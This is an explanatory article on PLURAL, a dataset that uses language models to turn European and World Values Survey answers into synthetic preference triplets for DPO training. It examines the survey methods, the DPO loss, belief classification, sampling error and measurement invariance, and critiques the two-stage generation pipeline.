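# Turning National Values Surveys into Synthetic Preference Data for Language Models

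## What do national values surveys ask, and what is a preference triplet?

A values survey asks a nationally representative sample of people what they consider right, important or justifiable. Social scientists have run such surveys across dozens of countries since the early 1980s, mostly to see how values differ between societies and change over time. The answers can also help train language models. Developers shape a chatbot's judgment partly by training it on preference data, which consists of examples of a better and a worse answer to the same request. Most of the people behind those examples have been Western and English-speaking, while values surveys cover far more of the world. But survey answers are recorded as ticks and numbers, so they have to be turned into sentences before a chatbot can learn from them how to answer.

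One way to turn survey answers into preference data is to have a language model rewrite them. The model receives the answers of a particular person in, say, Zimbabwe or Brazil, and writes a question such a person might ask a chatbot, a response they would favour and one they would not. The fullest attempt is *PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026), a dataset from Cornell University with roughly 500,000 of these synthetic examples for 20 countries.

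### The surveys

PLURAL draws on two long-running surveys, the European Values Study (EVS) and the World Values Survey (WVS). The WVS grew out of the EVS in 1981 under the political scientist Ronald Inglehart. The EVS is run about every nine years and the WVS about every five.

Both surveys aim to represent all adults living in private households, whatever their nationality or language. According to the European Values Study's *Methodology EVS 2017*, national teams draw random samples, interviewers go back repeatedly to find each person selected, and an interview lasts about an hour. Countries of more than two million people need an effective sample of 1,200, and smaller ones need 1,000. An effective sample of 1,200 is as precise as 1,200 people drawn independently. A survey that interviews in clusters needs more people to reach that precision, because neighbours tend to resemble one another.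 The World Values Survey sets the same thresholds and asks for 1,500 or more in large, diverse countries such as China and Brazil. The World Values Survey Association's *World Values Survey Wave 7 in South Korea*, for example, describes a two-stage draw across eight regions with a target of 1,200 adults. The draw left out the island of Jeju, home to less than 1% of the population.

WVS interviewers must read each question exactly as written and in the printed order, without explaining it. The wording does have to change in translation. The European Values Study's *EVS 2017* required a version in every language spoken by at least 5% of a country's people, while the WVS set the threshold at 15%.

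Agarwal and colleagues list face-to-face interviewing among the strengths of both programmes. It is the main method, but four of PLURAL's 20 countries had no face-to-face interviews. The fieldwork table in GESIS's *Joint EVS/WVS 2017-2022 Dataset* (GESIS is the German archive that holds the European data) shows that respondents in Japan and New Zealand filled in a postal questionnaire, Canadians answered on the web, and Americans answered on the web or by telephone. This probably matters most for the more sensitive items, since people have less reason to try to look respectable when they fill in a form alone than when an interviewer is in their home.

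The same table shows that interviewers in India, one of the countries on which Agarwal and colleagues test their data, worked only in Hindi, so the Indian sample includes only people who could complete the interview in Hindi. The Indian interviews took place in June and July 2023, outside the years in the dataset's title, while the American ones date from the spring of 2017. The University of Michigan's *WVS World Values Survey* gives 2024-2026 for the next WVS wave, and the European Values Study's *Survey 2026* reports that fieldwork began in its first country in December 2025.

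For the round that began in 2017, the EVS and WVS agreed to pool their results. Each still drafted its own questionnaire, and the items they shared became a common core. The joint file holds 156,658 respondents, 59,438 from the EVS and 97,220 from the WVS. The EVS contributed 36 countries and the WVS 66, and ten ran both surveys, so the file covers 92 countries and territories. It has only 231 variables, compared with 474 in the EVS file and more than 600 in the WVS file. Agarwal and colleagues accepted having fewer variables in exchange for broader coverage.

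PLURAL calls its source the "Integrated Values Survey" (IVS), but that name belongs to a different file. According to the World Values Survey's *WVS/EVS trend 1981-2022* (2024), the Integrated Values Surveys are a forty-year time series that users build by merging the two programmes' trend files. The series has 666,907 cases. The description gives the number of countries as 115 in its text and 120 in its table. PLURAL's reference list instead cites the joint 2017-2022 file, and the paper's figures of 156,658 respondents and 92 countries match the World Values Survey's *WVS/EVS Joint 2017 file* (2024). Both are free to download, but anyone who tried to retrace the work by looking for the IVS by name would get more than four times as many cases, some of them from 1981.

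### What an answer looks like

Most of the items about values use one of four answer formats. The examples here come from the World Values Survey's master questionnaire, and the EVS has a close equivalent of each.

| Format | Example | Possible answers |
|---|---|---|
| Importance rating | How important is family in your life? | Four steps, from "very important" to "not at all important" |
| Choice from a list | Which qualities should children learn at home? | Up to five of eleven, among them independence, imagination, religious faith and obedience |
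| Agreement scale | Do adult children have a duty to provide long-term care for their parents? | Five steps, from "agree strongly" to "disagree strongly" |
| Justifiability scale | Can avoiding a fare on public transport be justified? | Any whole number from 1 ("never") to 10 ("always") |

These formats differ in how much they make a person choose. A respondent can rate family, work, leisure and religion all "very important", and the answers then do not show which they would put first in a conflict. The list of children's qualities does force a choice, because picking obedience uses up one of five places. However, it does not distinguish an unticked quality that narrowly missed the five from one that the respondent dislikes.

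Agreement scales have either four or five steps. The item on whether men make better political leaders than women has four, with no midpoint, so everyone who answers has to lean one way. The item on whether men should have more right to a job when jobs are scarce has five, with "neither agree nor disagree" in the middle. The justifiability scale has the most steps, and the WVS uses it for 19 actions, including fare-dodging, tax-cheating, divorce, abortion, political violence and the death penalty.

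The pooled surveys differ slightly in wording. The European Values Study's web questionnaire, *Master Questionnaire CAWI mode* (2018), labels the third step of the importance rating "not important". The WVS uses the milder "not very important", and both answers are coded 3.

Neither programme makes it easy to answer "don't know". WVS interviewers do not read out the option and record it only if the respondent brings it up. The EVS web form shows it only after the respondent has tried to skip the question. In the American file that IHSN's *World Values Survey* (2024) catalogues, one of 2,596 respondents was recorded as answering "don't know" when asked whether it is justifiable to claim government benefits to which one is not entitled. Twenty-seven gave no answer, while 1,370 (52.8%) chose 1, "never justifiable", 330 chose 2, and 220 chose 3.

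The files are nearly complete, and every entry is a code that a statistician can count, but they do not record circumstances or reasons. For example, a respondent who rates fare-dodging 3 thinks it is seldom justified, but the file does not show whether the exceptions involve poverty, an emergency or a broken ticket machine.

### The preference triplet

A preference triplet consists of a prompt, a preferred response and a dispreferred response. The prompt describes a concrete situation, called the scenario, in the voice of a user who wants advice.

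One of PLURAL's triplets belongs to a Brazilian woman in her fifties with a lower secondary education. In the prompt, a factory worker says colleagues are planning an unofficial strike over safety after two accidents this month, and the worker is afraid of losing the job. The preferred response advises against joining because strikers without union backing can be fired and it is safer to report the hazards to the company or a government agency. The dispreferred response argues for the strike, saying that management cannot dismiss everyone and that waiting means another accident. The closest WVS item asks whether the respondent has joined a strike, might do so, or never would.

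"Preferred" has a narrower meaning here than in most chatbot training, where the worse answer is often wrong, rude or unsafe. Both responses to the factory worker are fluent and sensible, but they take different sides, and "preferred" marks the one that fits this respondent's survey answers. For the next respondent, the language model writes a new scenario and two new responses. In a triplet for an Indian man over sixty, a rice farmer facing a drought asks whether to switch to a crop that needs less water. The preferred response supports switching to conserve the community's water, while the dispreferred one defends the family's tradition and income. The hope is that a model trained on many such pairs will learn which side a person would take.

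### Bradley-Terry and the DPO loss

Training needs a rule that turns "this response rather than that one" into a number that a computer can push down. The customary starting point is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons. It gives every response $y$ to a prompt $x$ a score $r(x,y)$, and it makes the chance of one response beating another depend on the gap between their scores:

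$$\Pr(y_w \succ y_\ell \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_\ell)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

The preferred response is $y_w$ (the winner) and the dispreferred response is $y_\ell$ (the loser). The symbol $\succ$ means "wins against", and the function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning. A response that scores 1 point higher has a 73% chance, and one that scores 3 points higher has a 95% chance. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding the same amount to both doesn't change it.

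An older approach trains a second model to produce the scores. Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method Agarwal and colleagues use, does not need a second model. Gonzalez-Bonorino, Biriukova and Capra (2026) set out the derivation in *Synthetic Cultural Agents from Aggregate Anchors* for a related purpose. They train one adapter per country (a small set of weights added to a fixed base model) on pairs of synthetic responses, and the country's average survey scores determine which response in each pair is preferred.

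The argument starts from a compromise. Write $\pi(y \mid x)$ for the probability that a language model gives response $y$ to prompt $x$. One wants a model whose responses score highly, but one also wants it to stay close to the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the model as it stood before this training, so that it does not forget how to write. The training objective is therefore the average score minus a penalty, $\beta$ times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new model's probabilities have drifted from the old ones. The number $\beta$ is positive and sets the price of drifting. If the model could take any form at all, the best one, $\pi^*$, would satisfy

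$$r(x,y) = \beta \big[ \log \pi^*(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) + \log Z(x) \big]$$

where $Z(x)$ is a normalizing term that depends on the prompt and not on the response. That last fact does the work. Bradley-Terry needs only the gap between two scores for the same prompt, so $Z(x)$, which nobody could compute in practice, cancels out. What remains is a score one can read off the model's own probabilities. Put the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, in place of the ideal one, and the gap between the two responses becomes $\beta\Delta_\theta$, with

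$$\Delta_\theta = g_\theta(y_w) - g_\theta(y_\ell), \qquad g_\theta(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

The subscript $\theta$ stands for the weights that training may change. The term $g_\theta(y_w)$ is the amount by which the preferred response has become more likely since training began, on a logarithmic scale, and $g_\theta(y_\ell)$ is the same quantity for the dispreferred response. The DPO loss is the average, over the set $\mathcal{D}$ of all triplets, of how badly the model predicts the labels:

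$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|} \sum_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_\ell) \in \mathcal{D}} \log \sigma(\beta \Delta_\theta)$$

Some numbers may help. At the start the model and its reference are identical, $\Delta_\theta$ is 0, and each triplet contributes a loss of 0.69. Suppose training then raises the log-probability of the preferred response by 6 and lowers the other's by 4, so that $\Delta_\theta$ is 10. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the value Agarwal and colleagues chose for their main experiments, the loss on that triplet falls to 0.31 and there is still a good deal to gain by pushing further. With $\beta$ at 0.5 it would already be down to 0.007, and training would all but ignore the triplet from then on. A low $\beta$ thus lets the model travel further from where it began. (The shift in this example is gentler than it sounds. Spread over a response of 400 tokens, the word-pieces in which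 models write, a rise of 6 makes the average token about 1.5% more likely.)

The loss depends only on the difference between the two terms. If both responses became less likely, with a term of −5 for the preferred one and −15 for the dispreferred one, $\Delta_\theta$ would again be 10 and the loss would be the same. DPO therefore trains a model to distinguish preferred responses from dispreferred ones, but this does not guarantee that the model will write more like the preferred ones when it generates its own text.

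When the data are synthetic, it is also unclear what the probability in the Bradley-Terry formula refers to. Ordinarily, a person reads two responses and picks one, sometimes inconsistently, and the formula describes that inconsistency. The Brazilian woman never saw the advice about the strike. She answered a questionnaire, and the label records which response the generator, the language model that writes the triplets, wrote to fit her answers. Gonzalez-Bonorino and colleagues, whose labels follow mechanically from survey scores, say they use the formula as a criterion for fitting and not as an estimate of human choice. The same interpretation seems right for PLURAL. If a model trained this way gives a probability of 73%, that is not a forecast of how many Brazilians would choose the preferred response. The probability is even harder to interpret when respondents from one country disagree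 about the same prompt.

### Reach and usability

Agarwal and colleagues divide the difficulty of training models on the world's values into two parts: reach, or having data on values from many countries, and usability, or having those data in a natural form that training can use.

The surveys cover many countries outside the West, where datasets of human comparisons such as PRISM and Community Alignment have little data. Gathering new comparisons from representative samples in 92 countries would cost more than any research group could afford, but the EVS and WVS have already done the expensive part, finding the right people and getting them to answer. Models built for a particular language do not fill the gap by themselves. Agarwal and colleagues cite their own earlier research, in which regional models had learned the local language but still reflected American values.

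Survey records are not usable directly as DPO training data. The DPO loss needs a prompt and two competing texts whose probabilities the model can compute, but a survey record contains an interviewer's question and a code for the answer. The question is also not phrased the way people talk to a chatbot. Training on the question as the prompt and "never justifiable" as the preferred response would mainly teach the model to fill in questionnaires, but people who ask a chatbot what to do about an ageing parent do not want a point on a five-step scale.

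The generator has to supply a lot of missing text. The strike triplet is based on a few codes for political action and some demographic fields (country, sex, age band, schooling and size of town). The generator added the factory, the two accidents and several hundred words of argument on each side.

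## Which survey answers can be read as statements of values?

Values surveys also collect answers that aren't about values. The joint EVS/WVS file, for example, records how often people attend religious services, whether they think elections are fair and how far they got in school. Agarwal and colleagues therefore had to choose which answers to use, and from which respondents, before generating any text.

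### Sorting the questions

The file gives every item its own column, even when interviewers presented several items together. For example, obedience and independence have separate columns, although respondents chose from a single list of qualities for children to learn. A respondent's choice of obedience is more informative when we can also see which qualities they did not choose. Agarwal and colleagues used the survey documentation to regroup such items by hand into 59 question groups (sets of items that share an introduction).

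Two of the authors then independently labelled each group as prescriptive, descriptive or primitive. Prescriptive beliefs concern how people ought to behave or what goals are worth pursuing. Descriptive beliefs are perceptions of the world, such as the belief that an election was rigged. Primitive beliefs are explained below. Agarwal and colleagues wanted only the prescriptive groups because they thought the others do not specify what a chatbot should recommend to someone in a dilemma.

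The two coders agreed on 79.7% of the groups, or 47 of the 59. Some of that agreement would have come about by luck, and Cohen's kappa corrects for it:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement, and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if both coders had assigned labels at their usual rates without looking at the questions. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The reported kappa is 0.65, which is substantial by the usual rule of thumb and implies that chance alone would have produced agreement on about 42% of the groups. But both coders helped write the paper and worked from the same definitions, so the figure mainly indicates that they applied the definitions similarly and is not evidence that the definitions identify values.

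Agarwal and colleagues kept the 35 groups that either coder had called prescriptive. They reviewed the other 24 and restored six that they judged to signal a preference about how people ought to behave or what they should pursue. They dropped the remaining 18, leaving 41.

Both steps favour inclusion. The coders disagreed about only 12 groups, so at least 23 of the first 35 had two votes. The rest had one, and the six groups added later originally had none. As many as 18 of the 41 groups may therefore rest on one coder's judgement or on a second look. Favouring inclusion seems wrong, because keeping a bad group does more harm than losing the data from a good one. The generator will write a preferred and a dispreferred response even for a bad group, and will have to make up the value that separates them. Agarwal and colleagues released the spreadsheet with every label and decision, so others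 can repeat the work with a stricter rule.

### Rokeach's categories

Agarwal and colleagues attribute their three labels to the social psychologist Milton Rokeach, citing his 1973 book *The Nature of Human Values*. Rokeach's account of belief in the encyclopedia entry *Attitudes*, written with Smith, differs from theirs. In that account, a belief can describe something as true or false, evaluate it as good or bad, or advocate a course of action as desirable or undesirable.

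"Primitive" belongs to a separate classification, which sorts beliefs by how strongly they resist change and how much else would change along with them. The lecture notes *Attitudes, Values, and Beliefs* summarise a speech on advertising in which Rokeach arranged beliefs in five rings, with the most central in the middle. The two innermost rings hold primitive beliefs: those that everybody shares ("this is a table") and unshakable convictions about oneself. The third ring holds beliefs about which authorities to trust, the fourth holds beliefs taken from those authorities, and the outermost holds inconsequential beliefs, such as which razor shaves better. Rokeach and two colleagues tried to change all five kinds under hypnosis, and found that the primitive beliefs changed least and the inconsequential ones most.

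| Label | Meaning in PLURAL | Meaning in Rokeach |
|---|---|---|
| Prescriptive | How people ought to behave, or what goals are worth pursuing | Advocates a course of action as desirable or undesirable |
| Descriptive | Perceptions of external reality | Describes something as true or false |
| Primitive | Personal practices (main text) or faith-based truths (appendix) | The most central beliefs, which resist change the most |
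| Evaluative | No such label | Judges something good or bad |

The missing evaluative label matters most, because so many of the surveys' items are evaluations, including every item on the justifiability scale. *Social Values and Norms*, another encyclopedia article, separates values, which are beliefs about what is desirable, from norms, which are beliefs about what is acceptable, and justifiability items are about what is acceptable. Someone who answers 1 for divorce ("never justifiable") has more or less told an unhappily married friend not to divorce. Someone who answers 9 has said only that the friend may divorce, and might still hope that the couple will stay together. A triplet needs advice at both ends of the scale, but the high end gives only permission.

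Items about a respondent's own life pose a similar problem. *Towards a Sociology of Attitudes* criticises classical research on attitudes for blurring what people like to do with what they think everyone should do. PLURAL's example of a prescriptive belief is putting family before leisure, or the reverse. But the survey question is how important each is in *your* life, and a person can put leisure first without recommending that to anyone. This difference would hardly matter if a chatbot advised only that respondent, because the advice would reflect their own priorities. It matters more when a hundred people's answers train a model that will advise anybody in the country.

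Surveys can separate people's own values from their view of their culture's values by asking about both. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026) describes the Re3Culture dataset, in which participants answer 21 items from Shalom Schwartz's value survey and 24 from Geert Hofstede's survey of cultures, once for themselves and once for most people in their culture. They also describe both sets of values in their own words. This makes clear whether an answer is about the person or the society, but it still does not reveal what participants think everyone *should* do.

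Rokeach's definition of a value is also much narrower than PLURAL's. For Rokeach, values are abstract ideals, such as justice, freedom or security, that are not tied to a particular object or situation. An adult has tens of thousands of beliefs and hundreds of attitudes, but only dozens of values. By that standard, almost nothing in the EVS or WVS is a value. An answer to whether men make better political leaders is what Rokeach calls an opinion, which is a verbal expression of a belief, attitude or value. Sorting the question groups does not settle which of the three an answer expresses, and Agarwal and colleagues leave that inference to the generator.

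### God, strangers and strikes

Belief in God is the PLURAL appendix's example of a primitive belief, so it should be among the 18 discarded groups. Rokeach would have classified it differently. By content it is descriptive, since God either exists or does not, and in the speech on advertising he puts the question under authority, as something nobody can settle alone. The appendix's definition of "primitive" is close to what his encyclopedia entry calls faith. The label makes no difference here, because PLURAL excludes descriptive beliefs too. Leaving the question out probably loses little, because the importance of religion in a person's life and religious faith as a quality for children both belong to question groups that PLURAL treats as prescriptive, and they are better guides to the advice a believer would want.

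Trust in strangers is harder to classify. The surveys ask whether most people can be trusted or whether one needs to be very careful in dealing with people. The first option describes other people, while the second is close to advice. If a coder labels the item "descriptive", the filter drops it for not specifying what a chatbot should recommend. Rokeach held that every belief, even a purely descriptive one, predisposes its holder to act. His example in the encyclopedia entry is the belief that Columbus discovered America in 1492, which would decide which of two history books he bought for a young son. Similarly, a person who distrusts strangers will want different advice about renting out a spare room from one who trusts them, even if both value hospitality equally. So the filter removes information about which response a respondent would prefer.

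It may be right to remove the trust question anyway. If tenants in some city often fail to pay rent, a chatbot should learn this from evidence about the city. Training on preference triplets would instead teach it that distrust is one of the country's values, and it would keep recommending caution after the tenants had started paying.

PLURAL seems to have kept the item on strikes, since the published triplet about the Brazilian factory worker is about one. The item should arguably go if "primitive" means personal practices, as in the paper's main text, but there is no reason to call it primitive if the word means faith-based truths, as in the appendix. A respondent who would "never" join a strike could be a retired woman with no employer to strike against, a worker who is afraid of being fired, or someone who objects to strikes on principle, and only the last of these reasons is a value.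 In the triplet, the generator gave fear of losing one's job as the reason. That may be the Brazilian woman's reason, but a survey code cannot confirm it.

### A hundred people per country

Running the generator on every respondent would have been expensive, so Agarwal and colleagues sampled 100 people from each of 20 countries. They wanted each sample to resemble its country's population and had to decide which characteristics to match.

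They looked for demographic traits that go with differences in values. For each combination of traits and each value item, they calculated $R^2$, the share of the variation in answers that lies between demographic groups rather than within them. Sex, age and education together explained substantially more of the variation than sex and age alone, while finer divisions would have left too many groups nearly empty. Two sexes, four age bands (15–29, 30–44, 45–59 and 60 or over) and three levels of education make 24 groups, or strata. Each stratum has the same share of the sample as of the national population. If women aged 30–44 with a mid-level education make up 7% of a country, the sample of 100 should include seven of them.

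The number 100 came from a simulation. For each country, Agarwal and colleagues drew 10,000 samples at each of a range of sizes from 50 to 500, and measured how far the sample's mix of strata was from the population's. Their measure was the total variation distance,

$$\text{TVD} = \frac{1}{2} \sum_{s=1}^{24} \left| \hat{p}_s - p_s \right|$$

where $p_s$ is the share of stratum $s$ in the population and $\hat{p}_s$ its share in the sample. The result is the fraction of the sample that one would have to move to other strata to get a perfect match. A TVD of 0.05 in a sample of 100 means five people in the wrong place. Agarwal and colleagues looked for the smallest size at which 99% of the simulated samples came in below 0.05. In all 92 countries that size lay between 50 and 100, so they used 100 everywhere.

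This test is easy to pass. A proportionate sample matches the population's strata by design, and most of the remaining difference comes from rounding each stratum to a whole number of people. (With 24 equally large strata, a simple random sample of 100 would have an average TVD of nearly 0.2.) The simulation also doesn't include anyone's values. The hundred Brazilians will have about the right mix of ages, sexes and schooling, but they may not have the right mix of opinions on abortion.

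How far off might the opinions be? If a share $p$ of the population holds some view, the 95% margin of error for a simple random sample of $n$ people is about

$$1.96 \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For an even split among 100 people, the margin of error is 9.8 percentage points either way. For the surveys' standard effective sample of 1,200, it is 2.8 points. In the American survey, 52.8% of respondents called wrongly claiming benefits "never justifiable", but in a random sample of 100 that figure could easily be anywhere from 43% to 63%. For a view that 10% of people hold, the margin is smaller, at 5.9 points, but the sample may still contain anywhere from four to sixteen such people. A comparison between two countries with 100 people each has a margin of about 14 points, so it can reliably show only large differences on any single item.

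Stratifying reduces the error a little by removing the part that comes from drawing too many old people or too few graduates. It multiplies the margin of error by roughly $\sqrt{1-R^2}$, where $R^2$ is the share of the variation in an answer that the strata explain. If sex, age and education explained a tenth of the variation, which would be a lot for an item about values, the margin would shrink from 9.8 points to 9.3.

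Writing more triplets does not correct for an unrepresentative sample. The Indian training set has 18,096 triplets, but they all come from the same hundred people. If that hundred includes too many opponents of divorce, the scenarios based on them will overrepresent that view too. The sampling also does not correct for traits outside the strata, such as religion, region or language, so a hundred Indians with the right mix of ages could still include too many speakers of one language.

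None of this prevents PLURAL from serving its main purpose. A model that learns a country's broad tendency from 41 question groups can average over many items. The errors on different items will then cancel out, but only in part, because the same people answered them all. The problem is much more serious for anyone studying groups within a country, because an average stratum contains about four people. The remedy is to sample more respondents, and the surveys have over a thousand in nearly every country. Quadrupling the sample to 400 would halve the margin of error but cost four times as much.

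### Does the same answer mean the same thing everywhere?

Even in a perfect sample, "agree strongly" may not mean the same thing in Harare as in Tokyo. People have habits of answering, which survey researchers call response styles, that have little to do with the question. Some people tend to agree with any statement (acquiescence), some favour the ends of a scale, and others favour the middle. If these habits are more common in some countries than in others, they can be mistaken for differences in values.

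The statements that men make better political leaders and that men should have more right to scarce jobs both express the traditional view, so a respondent who agrees out of politeness is recorded as a traditionalist. On the justifiability scale, two people who disapprove of tax-cheating equally may choose 1 and 3 because the second dislikes sounding absolute. The generator may well write a flat condemnation for the first and allow for exceptions for the second. Lists are safer in this respect because a respondent cannot tick every quality.

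Statisticians have a formal version of the question, called measurement invariance. Suppose several items all reflect one underlying value. The answer of person $i$ in country $c$ to item $j$ is then

$$x_{ijc} = \tau_{jc} + \lambda_{jc}\,\eta_{ic} + \varepsilon_{ijc}$$

where $\eta$ is the person's position on the underlying value and $\varepsilon$ is noise. The loading $\lambda$ is how strongly the answer depends on the value, and the intercept $\tau$ is the answer that someone at the zero point of the value would give. If the same items hang together in every country, researchers speak of configural invariance. Metric invariance requires equal loadings as well, and allows one to compare how the value relates to other things, such as age. Scalar invariance also requires equal intercepts, and only then can one compare national averages. Say that the intercept for divorce is 3 in one country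 and 4.5 in another, perhaps because the translation uses a milder word for "justifiable". The averages will differ by a point and a half even if the two populations hold identical values.

Alemán and Woods (2016) found that self-expression values, a well-known index that Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel built from WVS items, did not measure the same thing across the survey's countries. They were among the few who had tested this, according to the survey methodologist Rudnev in *Is measurement invariance just a nonsense?* (2016). Rudnev had earlier attempted something similar with Hermann Dülmer, and reports that their statistical models did not converge because the countries differed too much.

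In *Misconceptions of Measurement Equivalence*, Welzel and Inglehart (2015) replied that this was the wrong test. They object to two of its premises, that a measure is valid only if its items correlate with one another and that patterns among individuals take priority over patterns among countries. The 2016 journal version uses the example of emancipative values, an index of items on topics such as child-rearing, gender equality, divorce and abortion. They argue that these items can be entirely uncorrelated among individuals while the national averages are still strongly linked to other features of societies, and they propose to judge a measure by such external links. In a rejoinder that Rudnev posted as *Christian Welzel addresses my criticism* (2016), Welzel complains that scholars who insist on internal coherence often dismiss measures that work well in practice.

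In *Non-invariance?*, Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues (2021) argued that the problem of non-invariance is overstated, partly because a values index is "formative". This means that its items together make up the value, as income and education make up social status, so they need not correlate. Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues replied in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research* that Welzel and colleagues had given too little theoretical reason for this view and had ignored the difficulty of validating such an index. The reply seems to have the better argument, because strong correlations with outside variables show that an index is useful for prediction, but not what it measures. National income also correlates with democracy, for example, but is not considered a measure of values.

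The outcome of this dispute has limited bearing on PLURAL, because Welzel and Inglehart's argument would not support its method even if they were entirely right. They defend national averages and concede that the items may not cohere within individuals, whereas PLURAL's generator infers a value from one person's answers to one question group. But PLURAL does not add items up into an index, so an index that fails the invariance tests does not automatically discredit its data. The risk is that the same answer to a single item can mean different things in different places, and the invariance tests cannot examine a single item on its own.

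Training a separate adapter for each country does not remove this danger. The adapter for Zimbabwe is trained only on triplets based on Zimbabweans' answers, but the same three language models wrote the triplets for every country, and they presumably interpreted "agree strongly" in much the same way each time. Giving the generator each answer relative to the respondent's own average on similar scales could at least reduce the effect of response styles. A 3 would then count as lenient from someone who otherwise ticks only 1s and as strict from someone who mostly ticks 6s.

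## How does a language model turn one person's answers into triplets?

Agarwal and colleagues use a pipeline with two stages. In the first, a generator receives one respondent's demographic profile, one question group and the person's answers, and returns five triplets with short responses. In the second, a generator expands each short response to the length of an ordinary chatbot reply. With $d_i$ for the profile of respondent $i$, $q_g$ for the questions in group $g$ and $a_{ig}$ for the answers, the stages are

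$$\text{Stage 1:}\quad (d_i,\; q_g,\; a_{ig}) \;\longrightarrow\; \{(x_k,\; s_{w,k},\; s_{\ell,k})\}_{k=1}^{5}$$

$$\text{Stage 2:}\quad (x_k,\; s_{w,k}) \longrightarrow y_{w,k} \qquad\text{and}\qquad (x_k,\; s_{\ell,k}) \longrightarrow y_{\ell,k}$$

where $x_k$ is the prompt of the $k$-th triplet, $s_w$ and $s_\ell$ are the short preferred and dispreferred responses, and $y_w$ and $y_\ell$ are the finished ones. Stage 2 does not receive the profile or the survey answers. Anything the finished responses convey about the respondent has to come through the prompt or the short response.

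### Stage 1: five short triplets per call

In the examples that Agarwal and colleagues print, each profile has six fields: country, world region, sex, age band, education and town size. The profile gives the scenario a personal setting, and the survey answers determine which side the preferred response takes.

The generator works on a whole question group at a time so that it can compare a person's answers. A rating of "very important" for work means less from someone who gave the same rating to family, friends and leisure. The drawback is that every group yields five triplets, whatever its size. A group with one question gets five scenarios about that question. The justifiability scale in the WVS covers 19 actions under one introduction, and even if only half of them reached the joint file, five triplets could not give each action its own scenario. The generator selects which answers to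 use, so the number of triplets about divorce, for example, depends partly on which topics are easy for it to write about.

Agarwal and colleagues wanted the scenarios to vary while the respondent's values stayed fixed, so they asked the language model for all five in a single reply. A model given the same request five times tends to repeat its most likely scenario. When it writes all five in one reply, the earlier scenarios are part of the text it is working from, so it can avoid repeating them. The approach comes from earlier research on getting varied responses from models.

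However, the five triplets also share the generator's single interpretation of a respondent's answers. If that interpretation is wrong, the error will probably appear in all five. The design provides 20,500 triplets for each country, but they come from only 4,100 interpretations.

### What the instructions are for

The Stage 1 prompt first explains what a preference dataset is, then requires that a user who saw both responses would prefer the one labelled preferred. A list of tips follows. Agarwal and colleagues do not justify each tip separately, but readers can infer most of the reasons from how DPO works.

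The question must be in the first person, from a user who wants advice about a situation. This makes the training prompts resemble the messages chatbots receive. It also means the response has to recommend something, which fits the rule Agarwal and colleagues used to select their question groups.

The scenario must be specific and realistic, because a chatbot can give much the same reply to everyone who asks whether family matters more than work. If a user asks whether to turn down a promotion because a parent is ill, the chatbot has to favor either family or work. But the survey doesn't include a promotion or an ill parent, so every detail that makes the scenario more realistic is one the respondent never mentioned.

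The question and responses must express the underlying value in different words from the survey item and its answer options, so that the model does not just pick up the questionnaire's vocabulary.

Both responses must take sides. Chatbots often list considerations for and against and leave the decision to the user, but two responses of that kind would differ mainly in wording. Since the DPO loss depends only on the difference between the responses, the model would mainly learn wording. DPO does little directly to make the model opinionated, because the preferred and dispreferred responses are equally partisan. Training that simply imitates the preferred responses would be more likely to have that effect.

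The dispreferred response must argue well for the view the respondent rejected. This is probably the most important instruction in the prompt, because if the dispreferred response were weak, or only a refusal, a model could tell the two responses apart by quality or tone and learn nothing about the respondent's values. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that arguing for the rejected view will often mean saying what to do rather than what not to do. The instruction also means that some good advice ends up in dispreferred responses. In the strike example, the dispreferred response suggests that the worker find out whether the law protects people who protest about safety. That is sensible whatever one thinks of strikes, but DPO trains the model to make the whole response less likely, including this advice.

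Two further tips for the generator are to use the demographic details and to write in English. The generator does not always follow the details. According to his printed profile, the Indian man in the rice-farming triplet lives in a town of between 100,000 and 500,000 people, but in the prompt he speaks of the rice his family has grown for generations "in our village". He is still deciding what to plant, so he is not a retired farmer who has moved to town. His profile also does not include the word "farmer". The generator seems to have made him a rice farmer because he is an elderly Indian man with less than a primary education.

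### Stage 2: from a position to a full reply

The Stage 1 responses tended to be terse, which Agarwal and colleagues attribute to the constraints in the prompt. A model trained on them might learn to give terse advice too. The Stage 2 prompt, only a few lines long, describes the model as a helpful assistant and supplies the user's question, with the short Stage 1 response as the position to maintain. It calls for a convincing answer that builds on that position.

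Stage 1 decides what each response should stand for, and Stage 2 writes it in a chatbot's style. This separation makes sense because the Stage 2 model doesn't receive the survey answers and so can't reinterpret them. But the printed prompt also omits the respondent's country, so the model can fit its advice to Brazilian conditions only if the question mentions Brazil. The question about the strike doesn't, and the advice is generic, referring to Human Resources, a "government occupational safety agency" and what employers may do "in many places".

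The work divides up as follows for one country of 100 respondents.

| | Stage 1 | Stage 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Profile, question group, answers | Prompt and one short response |
| Output | Five triplets with short responses | One full-length response |
| Calls per country | 4,100 | 41,000 |

For 20 countries this comes to 902,000 calls. Agarwal and colleagues say that scaling the pipeline up to all the surveys' respondents would be trivial. That is true of the code, but the calls would be expensive. Covering all 156,658 people would require about 71 million calls and yield some 32 million triplets. A more modest goal would be to cover a hundred people from each of the 92 countries, which would yield 1.9 million triplets.

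### Three generators, temperature 1.0 and English

To reduce bias specific to any one model, Agarwal and colleagues choose the generator at random from OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini, Mistral Large 3 from the French company Mistral, and DeepSeek-v3.2 from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Each model tends to reuse certain phrases, stock characters and kinds of advice, and these habits would appear throughout a dataset from a single generator. With three generators, each model's habits affect only about a third of the data.

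Choosing among the three models at random spreads these habits out but cannot remove the ones they share. If all three associate elderly Indian men with rice farming, switching between them will not remove that association. Agarwal and colleagues cite research showing that language models disproportionately reflect Western values, and they hope the survey answers will outweigh that tendency.

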